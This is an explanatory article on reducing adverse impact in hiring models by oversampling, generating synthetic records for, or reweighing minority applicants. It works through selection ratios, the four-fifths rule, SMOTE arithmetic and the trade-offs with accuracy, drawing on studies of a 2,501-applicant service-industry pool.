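# Oversampling Minority Applicants in Hiring-Model Training Data: Effects on Adverse Impact and Accuracy

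## Adverse impact and how a hiring model learns it

Adverse impact, or disparate impact, occurs when a legally protected group of job applicants is hired or passed at a substantially lower rate than another group. The term comes from United States employment law and concerns outcomes, so an employer can cause adverse impact without intending it. A hiring model is a statistical program that scores applicants, often using rules learned from the employer's past decisions. If the employer passed White applicants more often than Black or Hispanic ones, a model that imitates those decisions will tend to do the same. Oversampling is one proposed remedy. Before fitting the model, the developer adds copies or synthetic imitations of minority applicants who passed, until the pass rates in the data are equal or favour the minority group.

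The main test of that remedy on real applicants is *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023). It used the records of 2,501 applicants for US jobs in a female-dominated service industry, whom the employer had either passed to the next stage of hiring or screened out.

### Selection ratios and the four-fifths rule

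A group's selection ratio is the number of its applicants who pass divided by the number who applied. Dividing a minority group's selection ratio by that of a reference group, usually White applicants, gives the impact ratio. A value of 1 means that the two groups pass at the same rate. The employer in this pool passed 49.4% of applicants overall, but the groups fared very differently:

| Group | Share of applicants | Selection ratio | Impact ratio |
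|---|---|---|---|
| White | 36.6% | 0.60 | (reference) |
| Black | 28.3% | 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.60 = 0.77 |
| Hispanic | 19.1% | 0.37 | 0.37 / 0.60 = 0.62 |
| All non-White applicants | 63.4% | 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.60 = 0.72 |

US enforcement agencies have long judged such figures by the four-fifths rule, which comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies adopted the guidelines together. Under the rule, a selection ratio below four-fifths of the highest group's ratio generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 0.60 is 0.48, and both minority groups fall below that. To reach 0.48 for each group, the employer would have had to pass about 14 more of its roughly 708 Black applicants and over 50 more of its roughly 478 Hispanic applicants.

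Under the Guidelines, a gap smaller than one-fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger gap may not count if it rests on a handful of applicants and could easily be chance. Hickman and colleagues used the ratio rather than significance tests because with thousands of applicants even a trivial gap is statistically significant. The rule's legal standing has weakened. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the Guidelines are unlawful, and OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its own hiring regulations.

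An impact ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose that scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the White average is about 0.35 standard deviations above the Black average. A cut-off that passes 60% of White applicants will then pass about 46% of Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.77. If the employer raises the cut-off until only 10% of White applicants pass, about 5% of Black applicants will pass, and the ratio will fall to 0.51 even though nobody's score has changed. Hickman and colleagues therefore checked their models at two cut-offs, one that passed the top half of applicants and one that passed the top tenth.

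### From interview answers to a pass or a fail

Most hiring models are supervised, meaning that an algorithm learns from examples with recorded outcomes. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), a review of 328 articles on algorithmic bias, divides the process into four stages: generating the training data, fitting the model, testing it and putting it into use.

Generating the data means converting information about each applicant into numbers. Applicants in the service-industry pool recorded answers to five interview questions, which software transcribed. The researchers then turned the transcripts into predictors in six ways. One of the simplest was to count one- and two-word phrases, keeping those that appeared in at least 2% of interviews. Another was to measure the share of an applicant's words that fell into each of 93 dictionaries, including one for positive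 emotion. A survey with 16 scales, covering traits such as sociability and work ethic, provided more predictors.

Each applicant also needs a label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. Here the label was the employer's pass or fail decision. Machine learning researchers often call the label the "ground truth", but it is a recruiter's judgement, and human ratings can reflect an applicant's race, gender or accent.

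Fitting the model means estimating how predictors relate to labels. Logistic regression, for instance, assigns each predictor a weight so that the model's outputs are as close as possible to the recorded decisions. Other algorithms build branching rules or compare each applicant with similar past ones. Hickman and colleagues tried 11 algorithms because a result that held for only one would be weak evidence about hiring models in general.

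A model can fit its training applicants well by learning patterns peculiar to them, so the developer has to test it on other applicants. Hickman and colleagues split the pool into three parts of 832 to 835 people, keeping the pass rate for each group (White, Black and Hispanic applicants) nearly the same from part to part. They fitted every model on two parts and tested it on the third, rotating until each part had served once as the test. They resampled only the parts used for fitting, so the test applicants kept their original pass rates. The training impact ratio, which the researchers set by hand, can then be compared with the model impact ratio, which comes from the model's selections among the test applicants.

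Even this procedure can make a model look better than it is, because the test applicants come from the same intake as the training applicants. In their 2024 review, Hickman and colleagues rate a test on later applicants as the most rigorous kind, since an employer will use the model on people who apply after it is trained.

The model gives each applicant a number between 0 and 1, an estimated probability of passing. The employer ranks applicants by that number and passes those above a cut-off. A developer may use applicants' race while building the model, to measure gaps and to resample, but the finished model has to score people without it. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that US law generally bars employers from using race when scoring applicants.

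### How the gap gets through without a race column

Leaving race out of a model's predictors does not remove the gap in selection rates. In a simplified example, suppose that a model has one predictor, whether an applicant mentions earlier customer-service work, and that 50% of White applicants and 15% of Black applicants mention it. Suppose also that the employer passes 80% of those who mention it and 40% of those who don't, regardless of race. The pass rates are then 0.60 for White applicants and 0.46 for Black applicants, the same as in the real pool.

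An algorithm fitted to those decisions will correctly learn that applicants who mention customer-service work are more likely to pass. If the employer then sets the cut-off so that only those applicants get through, the selection ratios are 0.50 and 0.15, and the impact ratio is 0.30, compared with 0.77 for the employer's own decisions. The model increases adverse impact because the employer used to pass 40% of the applicants who didn't mention such work, and the model passes none of them.

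A model does not always widen the gap in its training labels. If its predictors hardly differ between groups, its impact ratio can be closer to 1 than the ratio in the labels. The result depends on how strongly the predictors differ by group and how much weight the algorithm gives to those that do. A model learns a gap that began as prejudice in the same way, because its training data contain lower labels for one group and predictors that partly track membership of that group, but no record of the recruiter's motive.

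### A low pass rate and a small headcount

A group in the training data may have a low pass rate or few members, and discussions of "unbalanced data" often conflate these two problems.

Black applicants can be badly under-represented in training data whose labels show no gap in pass rates, as in a pool of 1,000 White and 50 Black applicants where 60% of each group passes. If the pool instead had 1,000 applicants from each group, with pass rates of 0.60 for White applicants and 0.46 for Black applicants, the groups would be the same size but the gap would be as wide as in the service-industry pool.

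A low pass rate in the labels pushes the model towards predictors that separate the groups, as in the customer-service example. Under-representation does harm mainly when predictors work differently in different groups. If long interview answers go with passing among White applicants but not among Black applicants, an algorithm that minimises total errors over 1,000 White and 50 Black records will learn the pattern for White applicants. The model will then be less accurate for Black applicants, though it won't necessarily pass fewer of them. Personnel psychologists have traditionally held that such differences in how predictors work are rare in hiring, although the 2024 review notes that newer work challenges this.

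Each kind of resampling addresses one of these faults more directly than the other:

- Adding minority applicants who passed, as exact copies or as synthetic imitations, raises the group's pass rate in the training data.
- Adding passing and failing minority applicants in their existing proportions raises the headcount and leaves the pass rate alone. To match the roughly 915 White applicants in the pool, a developer would need about 207 extra Black records, some 95 of them passes and 112 of them fails.
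- Dropping records from the largest group also evens out the headcount. It leaves less data to learn from, and the 2024 review considers it the weakest way to balance representation.
- Reweighting, which gives some records more influence without adding rows, can do either job. It depends on which records get the extra weight.

The two corrections overlap. Adding only passing applicants makes the group larger as well as more successful, so it changes representation before the step meant to equalise it. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hidden some of the separate effect of equal headcounts in their data. Pass rates were the bigger problem in their pool anyway. Black and Hispanic applicants together outnumbered White applicants, so neither group was scarce like the 50 people in the example.

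### Accuracy, its baseline and the diversity-validity dilemma

Accuracy is the share of test applicants for whom the model's decision matches the label. It means little without a baseline. Hickman and colleagues describe a set of construction accidents of which about 98% were not fatal, so a program that always predicts survival is right about 98% of the time but never identifies a death. In the hiring pool, the employer screened out 50.6% of applicants, so a program that always predicts "fail" has an accuracy of 0.506 without using any applicant's answers. A hiring model's accuracy has to exceed 0.506 to show that its predictors add anything.

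Beating the baseline is weak evidence of merit, though. A rule that passes every White applicant and fails everyone else would agree with the employer on 60% of White applicants and 57% of the others, for an overall accuracy of about 0.58, but its impact ratio would be zero. The rule gains accuracy by reproducing the racial gap in the labels.

The cut-off also limits accuracy. The employer passed nearly half of its applicants, so a model that passes only the top tenth must disagree with the employer about at least 39% of all applicants, even if it ranks everyone perfectly. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed about 0.61, and accuracy figures at the strict and lenient cut-offs are not directly comparable.

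Agreement with past decisions also differs from validity, which is how well scores predict performance on the job. Researchers usually express validity as a correlation. Combined scores from the survey used in this applicant pool have had correlations of 0.16 to 0.25 with performance ratings in other groups of workers. Hickman and colleagues had no performance data for their applicants, so they could measure accuracy but not validity.

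Personnel psychologists have struggled for decades with the "diversity-validity dilemma", in which some of the best predictors of job performance show the largest gaps between racial groups. The standard example is multiple-choice tests of cognitive ability. Personality measures show smaller gaps but tend to predict performance less well, so an employer who replaces cognitive tests with them improves its impact ratio but may hire weaker performers. It is now less certain that cognitive tests are among the best predictors. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, start from the finding that earlier research had considerably overestimated the tests' validity, because it inappropriately corrected for having performance data only on people who got the job. According to HumRRO, a US personnel research organisation, the same line of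 work suggests that structured interviews may be the strongest predictor. Other psychologists dispute the revised estimates.

The usual advice is to look for equally valid predictors with smaller gaps between groups, but these can be slow and expensive to find. Oversampling is attractive because the employer can keep its predictors and change only the training examples. If that raised the model impact ratio without reducing accuracy, there would be little reason to train on the raw decisions.

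## Raising minority pass rates by copying or generating applicants

Oversampling changes only the training data, so it works with any algorithm. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023), a survey of 33 remedies for biased models, reports the criticism that this kind of remedy is intrusive because it alters the data set.

Before developers used oversampling to reduce adverse impact, they used it to help models recognise rare outcomes, such as deaths in the construction data, by copying the records of those outcomes. That version ignores which group a record belongs to. *Fair Class Balancing: Enhancing Model Fairness Without Observing Sensitive Attributes* (Yan, Kao and Ferrara, 2020) found that common balancing techniques can worsen unfairness in real data. In the service-industry pool, about 44% of the applicants who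 passed were White, so if the developer copied passing applicants at random, about 44% of the copies would be White. To reduce adverse impact, the developer has to choose the copies group by group.

### The procedure

1. Divide the applicants into a training part and a test part, and leave the test part alone from then on.
2. Choose the training impact ratio, r: 1 for equal pass rates, or more than 1 to favour the minority group.
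3. For each minority group in the training part, work out how many passing applicants to add.
4. Draw that many at random from the group's passing applicants in the training part. Draw with replacement, meaning that the same person can come up more than once, and add a copy for each draw.
5. Fit the model to the enlarged training part, with race left out of the predictors.
6. Score the test applicants, apply the cut-off, and calculate the accuracy and the model impact ratio.

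Hickman and colleagues ran these steps with r at 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, using the same value for Black and Hispanic applicants each time.

### How many applicants to add

Step 3 is less obvious than it looks, because every added applicant raises the group's headcount as well as its number of passes. Let s be the White pass rate, n the number of people in the minority group and p the number of them who passed. After the developer adds k passing applicants, the group's pass rate is (p + k) / (n + k), and the target is r·s. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives p + k = r·s·n + r·s·k, and so

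k = (r·s·n − p) / (1 − r·s)

Suppose the whole service-industry pool is the training data. About 549 of 915 White applicants passed, compared with 326 of 708 Black applicants and 177 of 478 Hispanic applicants. At r = 1 the target rate is 0.60, so the number of passing Black applicants to add is (0.60 × 708 − 326) / 0.40, or about 247. Adding only the 99 passes that the group is short of at its original size would raise its pass rate to 425 out of 807, or 0.53.

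| Training impact ratio | Target pass rate | Black applicants to add | Hispanic applicants to add | Times each real passing applicant counts, on average (Black / Hispanic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 27 | 101 | 1.1 / 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 247 | 275 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 656 | 597 | 3.0 / 4.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.84 | 1,680 | 1,403 | 6.2 / 8.9 |

The number of additions grows much faster than r because the denominator, 1 − r·s, shrinks as r rises. At r = 1.4 the copies outnumber the 2,501 real applicants, and the White share of the training data falls from 37% to 16%. There is also an upper limit on r, because no number of extra passes can bring a group's pass rate to 1 while the data still contain anyone from the group who failed. With a White pass rate of 0.60, r has to stay below 1.67. For an employer that passes 90% of White applicants at an early screen, the limit would be 1.11.

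Hickman and colleagues trained on two-thirds of the pool at a time, so they added about two-thirds as many applicants as shown here. The last column doesn't change.

### Why the split comes first

Suppose a developer makes the copies first and then splits all the rows at random into three equal parts, two for training and one for testing. If an applicant appears twice and one row lands in the test part, the other has a two-in-three chance of being in the training data. For an applicant who appears six times, the chance that at least one of the other five rows is in the training data is 242 in 243. The developer would then be testing the model largely on people it had trained on, and a model that had merely memorised them would look accurate. Synthetic applicants can also leak information about test applicants into training, since the developer builds each one from two real people, either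 of whom may end up in the test part.

Copying applicants before splitting the data also distorts the measurement of adverse impact. The test set would have the artificial pass rates instead of the employer's, with extra Black and Hispanic applicants whose answers resemble those of people who passed. A model would pass more Black and Hispanic applicants in this test set than in an ordinary intake, so its measured impact ratio would be closer to 1 than its real one.

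Leakage can occur without deliberate copying when one person appears in several examples. Researchers on automated hiring judgements often use First Impressions, which contains 10,000 fifteen-second clips from YouTube videos, and one person may appear in several of them. *Unsupervised Multimodal Learning*, a paper on recognising personality from video, proposes a new division of this data because the original test set is not independent of the people in the training clips. Mohamed and Schuller (2022), in *Normalise for Fairness*, kept each speaker's clips together when tuning models on the same data.

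Copies cause the same problem during tuning. Most algorithms have settings, such as how many branches a decision tree may grow, and developers choose them by testing on held-back pieces of the training data. If copies of one applicant appear in both the held-back piece and the rest, settings that favour memorising will appear to work best. Hickman and colleagues tuned each algorithm on the original training records and kept those settings for every oversampled version. They said they did this to change only one thing at a time, but it also avoids the problem. The drawback is that settings suited to some 1,670 distinct people may not suit a training set in which half the rows are duplicates.

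### Overfitting to the people who were copied

Copying an applicant's record adds no information about what passing applicants are like. It makes errors on that applicant count for more in training, and some algorithms respond by memorizing the applicant's details instead of learning patterns that apply to other applicants.

The effect is easiest to see with the nearest-neighbours algorithm, which scores a new applicant by looking at the most similar people in the training data. Hickman and colleagues considered settings of 3, 5, 10 and 15 neighbours. At r = 1.4, a passing Hispanic applicant appears about nine times on average. With the setting of 5, a new applicant who most resembles that person can have five copies of them as neighbours, and the estimated probability of passing is then 1, based on a single past decision. A decision tree with no depth limit can similarly grow a branch that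 fits one person.

Logistic regression is less prone to this problem, but not immune. If three passing and three failing Hispanic applicants mention the same former employer, the employer's name does not help predict passing in the original data. After copying at r = 1.4, the name appears for about 27 passes and three fails, so the algorithm may give it a positive weight. The counts of one- and two-word phrases in the interview transcripts create many opportunities for such accidental associations.

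Random sampling adds to the problem. At parity the developer makes 247 draws from 326 passing Black applicants, and on average about 47% of those applicants are never drawn while about a dozen are drawn three or more times. A second run with a different random seed copies a different set of applicants. Developers can average over many runs, or remove the randomness by giving every passing applicant in the group the same extra weight.

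### Synthetic applicants

The usual way to reduce overfitting is to add synthetic records instead of exact copies. The standard method for generating them is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which Nitesh Chawla and colleagues published in 2002. "Minority" in its name refers to the rarer class of record, not to ethnicity.

A small example with two survey predictors shows the arithmetic. Applicant A, who is Hispanic and passed, scores 4.0 for sociability and 3.0 for work ethic. Among the other passing Hispanic applicants, B scores 5.0 and 3.5, and C scores 2.0 and 5.0.

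1. Find A's nearest neighbour. The straight-line distance from A to B is √(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12, and from A to C it is √(2.0² + 2.0²) = 2.83, so B is nearer. (In practice the program finds several neighbours and uses one of them at random.)
2. Subtract A's scores from B's, which gives 1.0 and 0.5.
3. Multiply both differences by one random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.4, they become 0.4 and 0.2.
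4. Add them to A's scores. The synthetic applicant has 4.4 for sociability, 3.2 for work ethic and the label "pass".

The new point always lies on the line between two real people, so SMOTE never reaches beyond the space among known passing applicants. It also assumes that anyone between two people who passed would have passed too. That is reasonable for A and B, but it can fail when applicants pass for different reasons. Suppose a recruiter passed one applicant for exceptional sociability (6 on sociability, 2 on work ethic) and another for exceptional work ethic (2 on sociability, 6 on work ethic). The midpoint, with 4 on both, is an unremarkable candidate whom the same recruiter might well have screened out. Choosing close neighbours guards against this, but a small group may not contain any. Unless the developer first puts the predictors on a common scale, one that runs from 0 to 100 will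 also far outweigh one that runs from 1 to 6 in the distance calculation.

With interview text, it is harder to say what the synthetic applicant is. The answer depends on how the researchers turned the transcripts into numbers:

- **Phrase counts.** If one applicant says "customer service" three times and a neighbour never does, the synthetic applicant might say it 1.2 times. No transcript could produce that figure, though a model can still use it.
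- **Dictionary shares.** If 4% of one person's words express positive emotion and 2% of the neighbour's do, a value of 3.2% is perfectly possible. A real interview could have it.
- **Language-model output.** DistilBERT, a neural network for processing text, turned each answer into 768 numbers, which makes 3,840 predictors for the five questions. A point halfway between two such lists need not correspond to any answer that a person could give.

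Each training set had only about 118 passing Hispanic applicants. With 3,840 predictors, even the nearest of them may be far apart. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*, a study from Dundalk Institute of Technology, Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid warn that synthetic records may misrepresent the true distribution when there are many predictors, which can bring back overfitting.

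Hickman and colleagues generated synthetic applicants separately for each combination of group and outcome, so that a passing Black applicant was never blended with a failing applicant or a Hispanic one. They found "something uncanny" about using invented people in personnel decisions and noted that the method might be hard to explain to a judge and jury. Real and synthetic additions had similar effects on their models, so an employer could avoid these problems by adding real applicants instead, with little effect on the results.

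### Removing applicants instead

A developer can also reach the target pass rate by deleting minority applicants who failed. The number to delete is n − p/(r·s). Reaching parity requires deleting about 165 of the 382 failing Black applicants and 183 of the 301 failing Hispanic applicants. This changes each group's ratio of passes to fails exactly as much as oversampling does, without creating duplicates.

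Deleting minority applicants who failed loses information. At r = 1.4, only about 62 failing Black applicants and 34 failing Hispanic applicants would remain in the pool, leaving very little data for learning what separates a pass from a fail within either group. Deleting White applicants who passed would also remove many records. To bring the White pass rate down to the Black rate of 0.46, the developer would have to discard about 237 of 549 White passes, and the Hispanic rate would still be lower. Mohamed and Schuller add that the deleted records tend to include the challenging ones, which a model needs most.

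In the hiring study, undersampling mostly let the researchers see how models behave when the gap in the training data is wider than the real one. At r = 0.6, the formula for k gives a negative number, about −111 for Black applicants and −8 for Hispanic applicants, so Hickman and colleagues removed *passing* applicants from both groups, which no employer would want to do.

### Making the groups the same size as well

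Copying only passing applicants leaves the groups at different sizes. Once pass rates were equal, the pool would contain 915 White, 955 Black and 753 Hispanic applicants. To equalise group sizes too, Hickman and colleagues multiplied the number of White applicants by the target pass rate and increased the number of passing applicants in each minority group to that figure. They then added or removed failing applicants until each minority group was the same size as the White group.

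At r = 1, every group ends up with 549 passes and 366 fails. Hispanic applicants gain 372 passes and 65 fails, and Black applicants gain 223 passes. Slightly more Black than White applicants had failed, so the researchers first copied four failing White applicants to make up the difference.

The extra step changes the data considerably at higher ratios. With r = 1.4, each group has about 769 passes and 146 fails, so a real passing Black applicant counts 2.4 times instead of 6.2, and a Hispanic one 4.3 times instead of 8.9. That reduces the risk of overfitting to a few people, but the developer now has to delete about 62% of the failing Black applicants and half of the failing Hispanic ones. In the hiring study, equal headcounts raised the model impact ratio by only about 0.01 on average.

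Earlier evidence on equal headcounts comes from the First Impressions dataset. Crowd workers, not recruiters, compared 345,018 pairs of clips on five personality traits and on which speaker they would rather invite to an interview, and a statistical model turned the comparisons into scores between 0 and 1. The clips were ordinary YouTube videos, so the dataset is at best a rough stand-in for hiring. Of the 8,000 training clips, 6,870 showed White speakers, 847 African-American speakers and 283 Asian speakers. African-American speakers also received lower interview scores, though the correlation was weak (−0.07).

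According to Hickman and colleagues, Yan, Huang and Soleymani tried balancing this data in 2020 by resampling clips with replacement to equalise the groups' average scores and sizes. The resulting models' scores revealed less about a speaker's group, and their accuracy differed less by gender and race. The team did not examine adverse impact.

Mohamed and Schuller describe the 2020 procedure differently, as weighting clips by group, and they doubt that it solved the problem. In their own rerun, they weighted each clip in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so an Asian speaker's clip counted about 24 times as much as a White speaker's. Before balancing, the model's interview scores had a correlation of −0.13 with being African-American, about twice as strong as in the training labels, and the correlation was much the same afterward. Accuracy for African-American speakers was 0.12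 percentage points lower than for White speakers before balancing and 0.33 points lower after. The gap is small, but the models were only about 3.5 points more accurate than a program that gives everyone the average score.

The studies probably disagree because they equalised different things. Weights based only on group size don't change each group's average label, so the model still learns that African-American speakers score lower. When Mohamed and Schuller instead rescaled the labels to give each race the same average, the correlation shrank from −0.13 to −0.06. If Hickman and colleagues have described the 2020 procedure correctly, its gains could have come mostly from equalising the averages rather than the headcounts.

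### Which sizes to aim for, and whom to imitate

In the Dundalk study, Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues tested these choices more systematically. They combined three rules for setting group sizes with three rules for selecting the people to imitate, and tried the resulting nine methods on ten data sets with five algorithms and 50 random seeds.

The size rules are easiest to compare on the White and Black applicants in the service-industry pool:

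| Rule | White pass | White fail | Black pass | Black fail | Pass rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 549 | 366 | 326 | 382 | 0.60 and 0.46 |
| Keep the total, equalise pass rates | 493 | 422 | 382 | 326 | 0.54 |
| Add only passing minority applicants | 549 | 366 | 573 | 382 | 0.60 |
| Make all four cells equal | 549 | 549 | 549 | 549 | 0.50 |

Adding only passing minority applicants is ordinary oversampling at r = 1. The Dundalk formula for it looks different but gives the same 247 additions (549 × 382 / 366 − 326). Keeping the total fixed mixes oversampling with undersampling, because it removes about 56 people from each of two cells and adds about 56 to each of the other two.

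The developer can choose which people to imitate at random, choose those nearest the decision boundary (where a preliminary model is least sure whether they should pass), or choose at random with better odds for people nearer the boundary. The argument for favoring the boundary is that models make most of their mistakes there, particularly about disadvantaged groups. All nine methods then generated synthetic records with Fair-SMOTE, a variant of SMOTE that handles yes-or-no and categorical predictors separately.

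The researchers give detailed results for race in the Adult data set, which consists of US census records from 1994 with high or low income as the label. Logistic regression on the unaltered data had an impact ratio of 0.41 and an accuracy of 0.82. The nine methods produced these median impact ratios, with accuracy in brackets:

| Size rule | Random choice | Nearest the boundary | Weighted towards the boundary |
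|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the total, equalise pass rates | 0.73 (0.82) | 1.21 (0.82) | 2.46 (0.80) |
| Add only passing minority members | 0.80 (0.82) | 0.83 (0.82) | 0.88 (0.82) |
| Make all four cells equal | 0.79 (0.77) | 0.76 (0.77) | 2.23 (0.80) |

Adding only passing members of the minority group gave the steadiest results. It roughly doubled the impact ratio without a visible loss of accuracy, however the researchers chose the people to imitate. The other two rules were sensitive to that choice. An impact ratio of 2.46 is as bad as the original disparity, with the groups swapped, because the White selection ratio is then 0.41 of the minority group's. Equal cells reduced accuracy the most when the choice was random. High incomes are the rarer outcome in Adult, and raising them to half of the training data makes the model predict them too often. The same change improves balanced accuracy,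 the average of the accuracy on high earners and on low earners, from 0.68 to 0.76.

Over all ten data sets, the unaltered data ranked last of ten approaches on the impact ratio and first on accuracy, so the improvement without loss of accuracy in the Adult results does not hold generally. Imitating people nearest the boundary while keeping the total fixed ranked first on the impact ratio and fifth on accuracy, but only seventh on a measure that compares the groups' error rates. The three methods that add only passing minority members ranked second, third and fourth on the impact ratio, and third, fourth and sixth on accuracy. The methods that make all four cells equal took the bottom three places on accuracy and beat only the unaltered data on the impact ratio.

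Employers can reasonably use these rankings to choose which size rule to try first, but the rankings are a weak guide to how much they would gain. The data sets come from fields such as finance, health care, education and criminology. Of the 33 methods that Waller and colleagues surveyed, 32 had used the Adult data set, which has 48,842 records and 15 columns. The hiring pool was far smaller and, in some versions, had thousands of text predictors. Boundary-based selection is the part least likely to carry over to hiring, because it depends on a preliminary model that can identify borderline applicants, and the best model in the hiring study agreed with the employer only about 70% of the time.

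## Weighting applicants instead of copying them

Copying an applicant's record is an indirect way to give that applicant more influence on the model. Most fitting programs accept a weight for each training record, so a developer can set that influence directly. Each applicant then appears once, and the developer doesn't invent or delete any records.

### The reweighing formula

The best-known scheme is reweighing, which the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders (2011) set out in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Another of their methods changed the recorded outcomes of some people, and they wanted something less intrusive. In reweighing, an applicant's weight depends only on group and outcome:

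weight = expected share of applicants with that group and outcome / observed share

The expected share is the share that would occur if every group passed at the same rate. In the service-industry pool, Hispanic applicants make up 19.1% of applicants and 49.4% of all applicants passed, so the expected share of Hispanic applicants who passed is 0.191 × 0.494, or 9.4%. Only 37% of Hispanic applicants passed, so the observed share is 0.191 × 0.37, or 7.1%. Dividing the expected share by the observed share gives a weight of 1.34.

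The group's size appears in both shares and cancels out. The weight for a pass is therefore the overall pass rate divided by the group's own pass rate, and the weight for a fail is the same calculation with fail rates:

| Group | Weight for a pass | Weight for a fail | Weighted passes | Weighted fails | Weighted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.494 / 0.60 = 0.82 | 0.506 / 0.40 = 1.27 | 452 | 463 | 0.494 |
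| Black | 0.494 / 0.46 = 1.07 | 0.506 / 0.54 = 0.94 | 350 | 358 | 0.494 |
| Hispanic | 0.494 / 0.37 = 1.34 | 0.506 / 0.63 = 0.80 | 236 | 242 | 0.494 |

Reweighing makes the weighted pass rates equal without changing representation, because each group's weights still add up to its real headcount (452 + 463 = 915 for White applicants). A developer who also wants the groups to have equal influence can multiply every Black applicant's weight by 915/708 and every Hispanic applicant's by 915/478.

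These weights are mild because the groups are large and the pass rates are not extreme. Small cells can get much larger weights. Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten job applicants, where four of the five men and two of the five women succeeded. The one unsuccessful man gets a weight of 2, the highest in the data, so his record alone accounts for a fifth of the total weight.

The original method also handles only two groups at a time, and Kamiran and Calders suggest merging the rest. AIF360, an open-source toolkit that includes reweighing, likewise has the developer sort groups into privileged and unprivileged. Merging would be a mistake in this pool. If all non-White applicants are merged, every pass among them gets a weight of 1.15 and every fail 0.89. The weighted pass rate is then 0.52 for Black applicants and 0.43 for Hispanic applicants, against 0.494 for White applicants.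 The merged group reaches parity, but Hispanic applicants still have an impact ratio of 0.87 in the training data. Separate weights for each group avoid this.

### Why a weight of k equals k copies

Logistic regression looks for the coefficients that minimise the total error over the training records. If the error on one applicant is e, including that applicant k times adds k·e to the total. Including the applicant once with a weight of k also adds k·e, because the weight multiplies the error. The totals are the same for every set of coefficients, so the same coefficients minimise both.

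Weights can also be fractional. Oversampling to parity counts passing Black applicants 1.76 times on average, but some more often than others, while a weight of 1.76 counts them all equally.

The same reasoning applies to the rule in the Dundalk study that keeps the total number of records fixed and equalises pass rates. Its target cell sizes are the expected counts used in reweighing, so the developer adds and removes rows to reach the same totals that reweighing reaches with fractional weights.

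### Where the two part ways in practice

The randomness in copying has only drawbacks in this setting. According to *Misaligned by Design* (2025), a paper on incentives in machine learning, resampling wastes data by leaving some records out and wastes computation by repeating others. The one advantage the paper describes is that resampling lets a developer draw a single record repeatedly to express more complicated preferences about errors. That matters mainly when there are more than two possible outcomes, and a pass-or-fail screen has only two.

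Some algorithms do not accept weights, and basic nearest-neighbour programs often fall into this group. Waller and colleagues classify all methods that alter the training data as independent of the model, but *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard information sheets on such methods, adds the condition that the model must be able to use the weights. For models that cannot, Kamiran and Calders convert the weights into sample sizes and draw records at random from each cell until they reach its sample size.

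Decision trees accept weights but may treat them differently from copies. To limit overfitting, modelers often require every final branch to contain a minimum number of training records, such as five. Five copies of one applicant meet that minimum, but one applicant with a weight of 5 is only one record in programs that count rows. In those programs, weighting protects better against a branch that fits one person.

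Neural networks raise the opposite concern. Their training usually relies on stochastic gradient descent, in which the program adjusts the model after looking at a small random batch of records instead of all of them. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, confirm that the two methods aim at the same total error, then show that they can reach different answers. In their example one group supplies 10% of the training records but ought to count for 60%, so each of its records has a weight of 6. Suppose the model is already close to the right answer and the step size is 0.5:

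- With weights, nine steps in ten draw a record from the other group and leave the model where it is. The tenth pushes it towards the right answer with a force six times too large for the step size, and it lands twice as far away on the other side. On average, each step multiplies the squared distance from the right answer by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3.
- With resampling, six steps in ten draw a record from the small group, and each halves the distance. The average multiplier is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55.

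Training moves the weighted model from a better solution to a worse one, while the resampled model stays at the better one. A smaller step size would help, but the developer has to know to choose it.

The danger grows with the size of the weights. The weights in the table above run from 0.80 to 1.34, which should not cause problems for any training procedure. Weights of 6 to 9, equivalent to oversampling to a training impact ratio of 1.4, could cause problems for a neural network. Logistic regression on a few thousand applicants can avoid the problem by using all the records at every step.

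Weighting makes tuning safer because the same person's record cannot appear in both the held-back data and the data used for fitting. The developer still has to choose whether to weight the held-back records when scoring them. Unweighted accuracy is higher for settings that reproduce the employer's past decisions, including the gap between groups, while weighted accuracy is higher for settings that agree with the equalised data.

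Copying applicants also interferes with settings the developer has already tuned. Many programs minimize the total error plus a penalty for large coefficients. Oversampling at r = 1.4 more than doubles the number of records, which raises the total error in programs that sum errors instead of averaging them, so the same penalty restrains the model less. Reweighing leaves the total weight unchanged, so settings tuned on the original records, like those of Hickman and colleagues, would carry over better.

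### The overall pass rate or the White pass rate

Reweighing moves every group to the overall pass rate of 0.494, while oversampling raises the minority groups to the White rate of 0.60. Kamiran and Calders kept the overall rate unchanged because they had in mind decisions with limited places, such as a bank granting a fixed number of loans, where the model should approve about as many people as before.

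The choice between weighting and oversampling affects how applicants rank less than it might seem. Dividing each group's pass weight by its fail weight gives 0.65 for White applicants, 1.15 for Black applicants and 1.66 for Hispanic applicants. Relative to the White figure, the minority figures are 1.76 and 2.55, the same as the number of times that oversampling at parity counts a passing Black or Hispanic applicant. Both methods therefore change the groups' relative odds of passing in the training data by the same factors. Oversampling also gives minority applicants more total influence and raises the pass rate of the whole training set from 0.49 to about 0.58. An employer that passes everyone whose estimated probability exceeds 0.5 would then tend to pass more people, but one that takes the top half of the ranking would not.

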